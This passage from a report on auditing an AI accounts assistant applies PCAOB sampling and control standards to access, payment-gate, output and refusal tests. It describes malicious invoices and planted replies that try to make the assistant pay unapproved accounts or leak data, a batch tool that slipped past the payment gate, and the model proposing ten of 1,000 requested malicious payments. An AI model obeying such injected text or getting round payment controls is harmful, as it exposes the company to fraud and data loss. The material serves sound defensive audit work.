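*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, says auditors should ordinarily count an item they cannot test as a deviation. In its example, where the auditor can tolerate a 5% deviation rate, a sample of 60 with no deviations may be good enough, but two or more may be too many. The six untestable questions therefore rule out a favourable conclusion for the full nine months, even though every question with records passed.

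The auditor could replace the six questions with others from different dates. If those also pass, 60 results with no deviations put the 95% upper bound on the deviation rate at about 4.9%. But that bound applies only to the 245 days with records, so the auditor has to limit the conclusion to those days.

The direct test in July does not cover the gap either. The program and its settings had the same hashes on 3 May and 1 June, so the auditor can apply the July result to the periods before and after the gap. But matching hashes cannot rule out a temporary change between those dates. Repeating the test in October would show only that the check works in October.

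Evidence from May might help, such as a backup of the log or the model provider's copy of the text it received. If neither exists, the claim stays undetermined for those four weeks. The company can start copying the log to a second server, and the auditor can sample later months to confirm the records are complete.

### Action layer: a tool added after the test

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without approval, no payment runs to an account outside the supplier file, or takes a supplier's daily total above $10,000 |
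| Control and owner | Payment gate; head of payments engineering |
| Version | Gate 4.2, with the same rule file all period |
| Direct control test | 14 July: 32 requests sent straight to the gate; 12 that should pass, 20 that it should stop |
| Population and sample | All 58,340 transfers on the bank's statement made with the assistant's credentials; no sampling |
| Result | All 32 requests as expected; 58,128 transfers match a payment entry in the gate's log, with approval where required |
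| Exceptions | 212 transfers with no payment entry, all made with a tool added on 18 August; log unavailable for four hours on 3 June |
| Declared scope | Excludes payments by clerks on the bank's website, the quality of clerks' reviews, and false accounts already in the supplier file |
| Conclusion | Supported for the original payment tool; undetermined for the new tool until tested |

The log outage on 3 June mattered much less than the gap in May, because the gate blocks payments when it cannot write to its log, and the bank's statement shows no transfers by the assistant during those hours.

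The 212 unmatched transfers are more serious. Five weeks after the direct test, the company gave the assistant a tool that uploads many payments in a single file. An engineer registered the tool as a file upload, so the gate logged 31 uploads without reading the account numbers inside them.

The July test is still good evidence for the original tool, whose rules and code have not changed, but it is no evidence for the batch tool. All 212 payments went to accounts in the supplier file and stayed within the limit, but that does not show a control was working.

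On 5 October, the auditor uploaded a file with two small payments, one to Harlow's real account and one to an account opened for the test. Someone at the bank was ready to cancel both. The gate allowed the file, so the claim about the batch tool went from undetermined to contradicted. A single forbidden payment is enough for that finding because, as PCAOB notes, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does.

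The company then released gate 4.3, which treats the upload as a payment and checks every line. Because the gate's code had changed, the auditor repeated all 32 original requests and added batch versions of the 20 forbidden ones. The auditor also tested the two tools together by submitting a single $6,000 payment to Harlow and then a batch containing another $6,000. If each tool kept its own daily total, both payments would go through, and separate tests of the two tools would miss the fault.

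Even if gate 4.3 passes every test, the finding for 18 August to 30 September still stands. When an auditor reports on controls as of a particular date, the PCAOB lets the auditor rely on a replacement control that has been in effect long enough to test. An auditor reporting as of 31 December might therefore rely on gate 4.3, but one reporting as of 30 September could not.

The declared scope also excludes the quality of the clerks' reviews, because the company claims only that someone approves each payment. If it claimed that no fraudulent payment above $10,000 goes through, it would need both the gate to hold the payment and the clerk to review it carefully. The PCAOB treats controls needed in combination as a single procedure, so the auditor would count a failure of either as a deviation.

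### Output layer: a clean result

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No message or link carries company data to an unapproved destination |
| Control and owner | Email recipient limit, link and image removal, and list of approved hosts; head of platform security |
| Version | Recipient limit 2.3; renderer 5.0 to 5.2 |
| Direct control test | 30 planted replies aimed at an unapproved server, covering six forms of link or image in five displays; 30 aimed at an approved host; 12 emails, eight of them to unapproved addresses |
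| Population and sample | All 14,870 emails in the mail gateway's log; the planted replies on every renderer release |
| Result | No request reached the unapproved server; all approved content loaded; the system blocked the eight forbidden emails and sent the other four; every logged email went to an approved address |
| Exceptions | None found in these tests |
| Declared scope | Excludes replies shown to staff, and data sent to an approved recipient who should not have it |
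| Conclusion | Supported for the whole period |

The auditor tested link removal and the host list separately, so that neither could hide a failure of the other. The evidence reaches E4 because the company repeats the planted replies with each release. The company ran them on version 5.0, and the auditor ran them on 5.1 in July and 5.2 in September.

The output layer may have faults that the exceptions row does not list. The PCAOB tells auditors not to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies, because an audit gives no assurance that they found them all. The exclusions also allow some harmful outputs. For example, an email that sends another supplier's balance to Harlow would pass, since Harlow is an approved recipient.

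### The refusal entry

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model propose the payment that a malicious invoice requests? |
| Version and owner | The model and instructions in use until 2 September; product manager |
| Test conditions | July; input filter off; 1,000 invoices from 20 templates; one attempt each; no adaptive attacks |
| Result | The model refused 990 invoices and proposed ten payments |
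| Exceptions | The provider replaced the model on 2 September, and nobody repeated the test |
| Declared scope | Invoices that request payment to a new account; excludes requests for data |
| Conclusion | See the wording below |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a useful sample conclusion for its lowest level of assurance. It states that the evaluators worked for three weeks through an API, then says only that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The accounts company's auditor could be equally specific:

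"In July 2026, with the input filter off and one attempt per invoice, the model refused 990 of 1,000 malicious invoices made from 20 templates. This result applies to the version in use until 2 September. It is not evidence that the access check, the payment gate or the output limits work."

The gate blocked the ten payments that the model proposed, which the auditor can note in the action entry alongside the direct requests.

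### Why one layer's pass cannot fill another's gap

The table applies the four judgements to the file as it stood after the October test of the batch tool, before the company released gate 4.3.

| Entry | Control maturity | Evidence strength | Test outcome | Claim status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: access check | 2 | E3 | Pass | Supported, except 4 to 31 May: undetermined |
| Action: original payment tool | 2 | E3 | Pass | Supported |
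| Action: batch tool | 0 | E3 | Fail | Contradicted from 18 August |
| Output: recipients, links and images | 3 | E4 | Pass | Supported |
| Refusal | Not rated | E3 | 990 of 1,000 refused | Supported for the old model; undetermined since 2 September |

The access check and the batch tool both have E3 evidence, but the access check passed its test and the batch tool failed. The access check's pass also doesn't fully support its claim. Adding the scores together would hide both the difference in results and the gap in support.

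The output layer's clean result does not make up for the missing records in May. Suppose the access check was off on 12 May when a junior clerk asked the assistant about salaries, and the assistant fetched the payroll file and the clerk read everyone's salary in the chat window. The output controls would still have worked as specified, because nobody sent an email or loaded an outside link, and the payment gate would have had nothing to check.

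Auditors accept compensating controls, which make up for a failure elsewhere, but the PCAOB requires them to be precise enough to prevent or detect the error in question. For example, the bank might refuse transfers to any account the company has not registered. Once the auditor had tested that check, it could reduce the severity of the batch tool's failure. A limit on email recipients could not reduce it, because that limit does not affect payments.

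*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) applies the same principle to tests, which are valid only if they can produce the kind of evidence the claim needs. An auditor cannot determine from planted replies, however many there are, who could read the payroll file in May.

Chung and Badhe rate a whole workflow at the lowest level that the evidence supports for any claim that matters, and if any such claim is undetermined, so is the workflow. The accounts assistant therefore cannot get a favourable overall conclusion. The auditor might write: "From 18 August to 30 September, the assistant could pay an unapproved account through the batch tool. We could not determine whether it respected staff permissions from 4 to 31 May. The other layer claims we tested held within their declared scopes."

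The summary should start with the problems. When auditors give no opinion, the PCAOB tells them not to list the procedures they performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. Similarly, a buyer could overlook the gap in May if the summary opened with a long list of passed tests. A person also has to sign the summary. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI systems to produce audit evidence, but reserve the opinion for a named human with the authority to withhold it.

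### Retesting after a change

The file needs a list of changes that links each one to the entries it affects.

| Change in 2026 | Entry affected | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New records server, 1 June | Input | The 50 document requests, and a check that the log is complete |
| Renderer 5.2, August | Output | All planted replies |
| Batch tool, 18 August | Action | Every payment rule through the new tool, and both tools together |
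| New model, 2 September | Refusal | The 1,000 invoices, with some new attacks |
| Gate 4.3, October | Action | The original 32 requests and the batch versions |

The auditor tested the batch tool almost seven weeks after the company added it, though the company could have tested it on the first day. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests that go through every registered tool and fail any without a declaration. They also catch a new tool that takes a file path under an unexpected name. A check for missing declarations alone would probably have missed the batch tool, because the engineer had declared it as the wrong type. The company also needs a rule that any tool able to reach the bank counts as a payment tool.

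*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* also recommends keeping a table of the permission system's decisions, rerunning it after every change, and having someone approve each decision that differs. The auditor's 32 requests could start such a table for the payment gate. This advice comes from the developers' own project, which no outsider had reviewed.

*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) treats expiry as a reason to recalculate assurance, along with changes to the policy, model or evidence. An expiry date is especially appropriate for the refusal entry.

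The company can sometimes answer part of the question from old logs, without a new test. For example, if it wanted to lower its daily limit to $5,000, it could replay the log to see which past payments the new gate would have held. The replay would not show what the assistant would have done next, such as splitting a payment or trying another tool.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with two proposed gates that let an agent act again after a refusal. A log of 7,200 past episodes was not enough to decide on either gate. Restarting only the blocked episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as live testing with half as many agent calls, not counting the calls used to produce the original log. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new gate. To use it, the accounts company would have to save both the assistant's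 state before each payment request and the gate's decision.

### Scoring controls from a code repository

Another way to assess the company's controls is to read its code. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) score each control from 0 to 3 based on specified files. They then use fixed rules to turn the scores into ratings of how feasible various attacks are, drawing on MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The same scores and rules always produce the same ratings. They checked 302 logical conditions with a solver and found no violations, which shows that the rules behave consistently. The ratings can still be wrong if the scores do not match the running system.

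The framework has 62 controls, and Huang and colleagues scored 15 of them in five public projects. The 15 do not include the framework's controls for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs, reviewing its plug-ins, or testing it for jailbreaks. The researchers explain that evidence of many controls is kept outside public repositories, for example in internal security reviews, supplier checks, incident exercises and monitoring procedures. They scored a control as 0 if they could not find evidence of it, and acknowledge that this may make attacks look more feasible than they are.

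The scores can also be too generous. The accepted evidence for access control is the project's readme, security policy and documentation, so a project can earn points by describing a check that nobody has tested. Two assessors scored 15 controls in each of two projects and gave the same score in 60% of cases. Their scores differed by more than one level only once, over whether KServe, a system for running AI models, scanned its code for vulnerabilities. Most disagreements arose where documents described a practice but no dedicated file provided evidence of it.

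Chung and Badhe report higher agreement (two assessors matched on 19 of 20 judgements), but this is weak evidence that their method is more reliable. One assessor had designed the scale, the other worked at the same company, and 12 of the 20 judgements were in categories where the answer never varied. They also used only public documents and did not run their proposed tests on any product.

The two methods treat missing evidence differently. Huang and colleagues' rule would score the input layer 0 for May, the same as having no access check, so a company cannot benefit from losing its records. "Undetermined" is more accurate and shows that the company needs to repair its logging. PCAOB's approach has some of the advantages of both, because the auditor counts the six untestable questions as deviations but must also consider why they were untestable.

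Both methods prevent strong controls from hiding the absence of an essential one. Huang and colleagues designate some protections as "core" for each attack, and if one is absent, the attack gets the highest feasibility rating regardless of the others. When they raised up to eight controls per project to the top score, at least one attack in every project kept the highest feasibility rating.

In a stricter version that treated every control as essential, all five projects got the worst possible result both before and after the improvements. The accounts assistant's overall conclusion has the same drawback, because fixing the context log would not change it while the batch tool was still failing. The company can show that progress only if the file keeps a separate entry for each layer.

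The accounts company's auditor could also use the company's private repository. The tool list there would show that the batch tool was registered as a file upload, and a careful reader might spot the mistake before the assistant made any payments with it. The repository would not show which settings were live in May or whether the gate was running, so the auditor would still need the live system's records and the forbidden requests.
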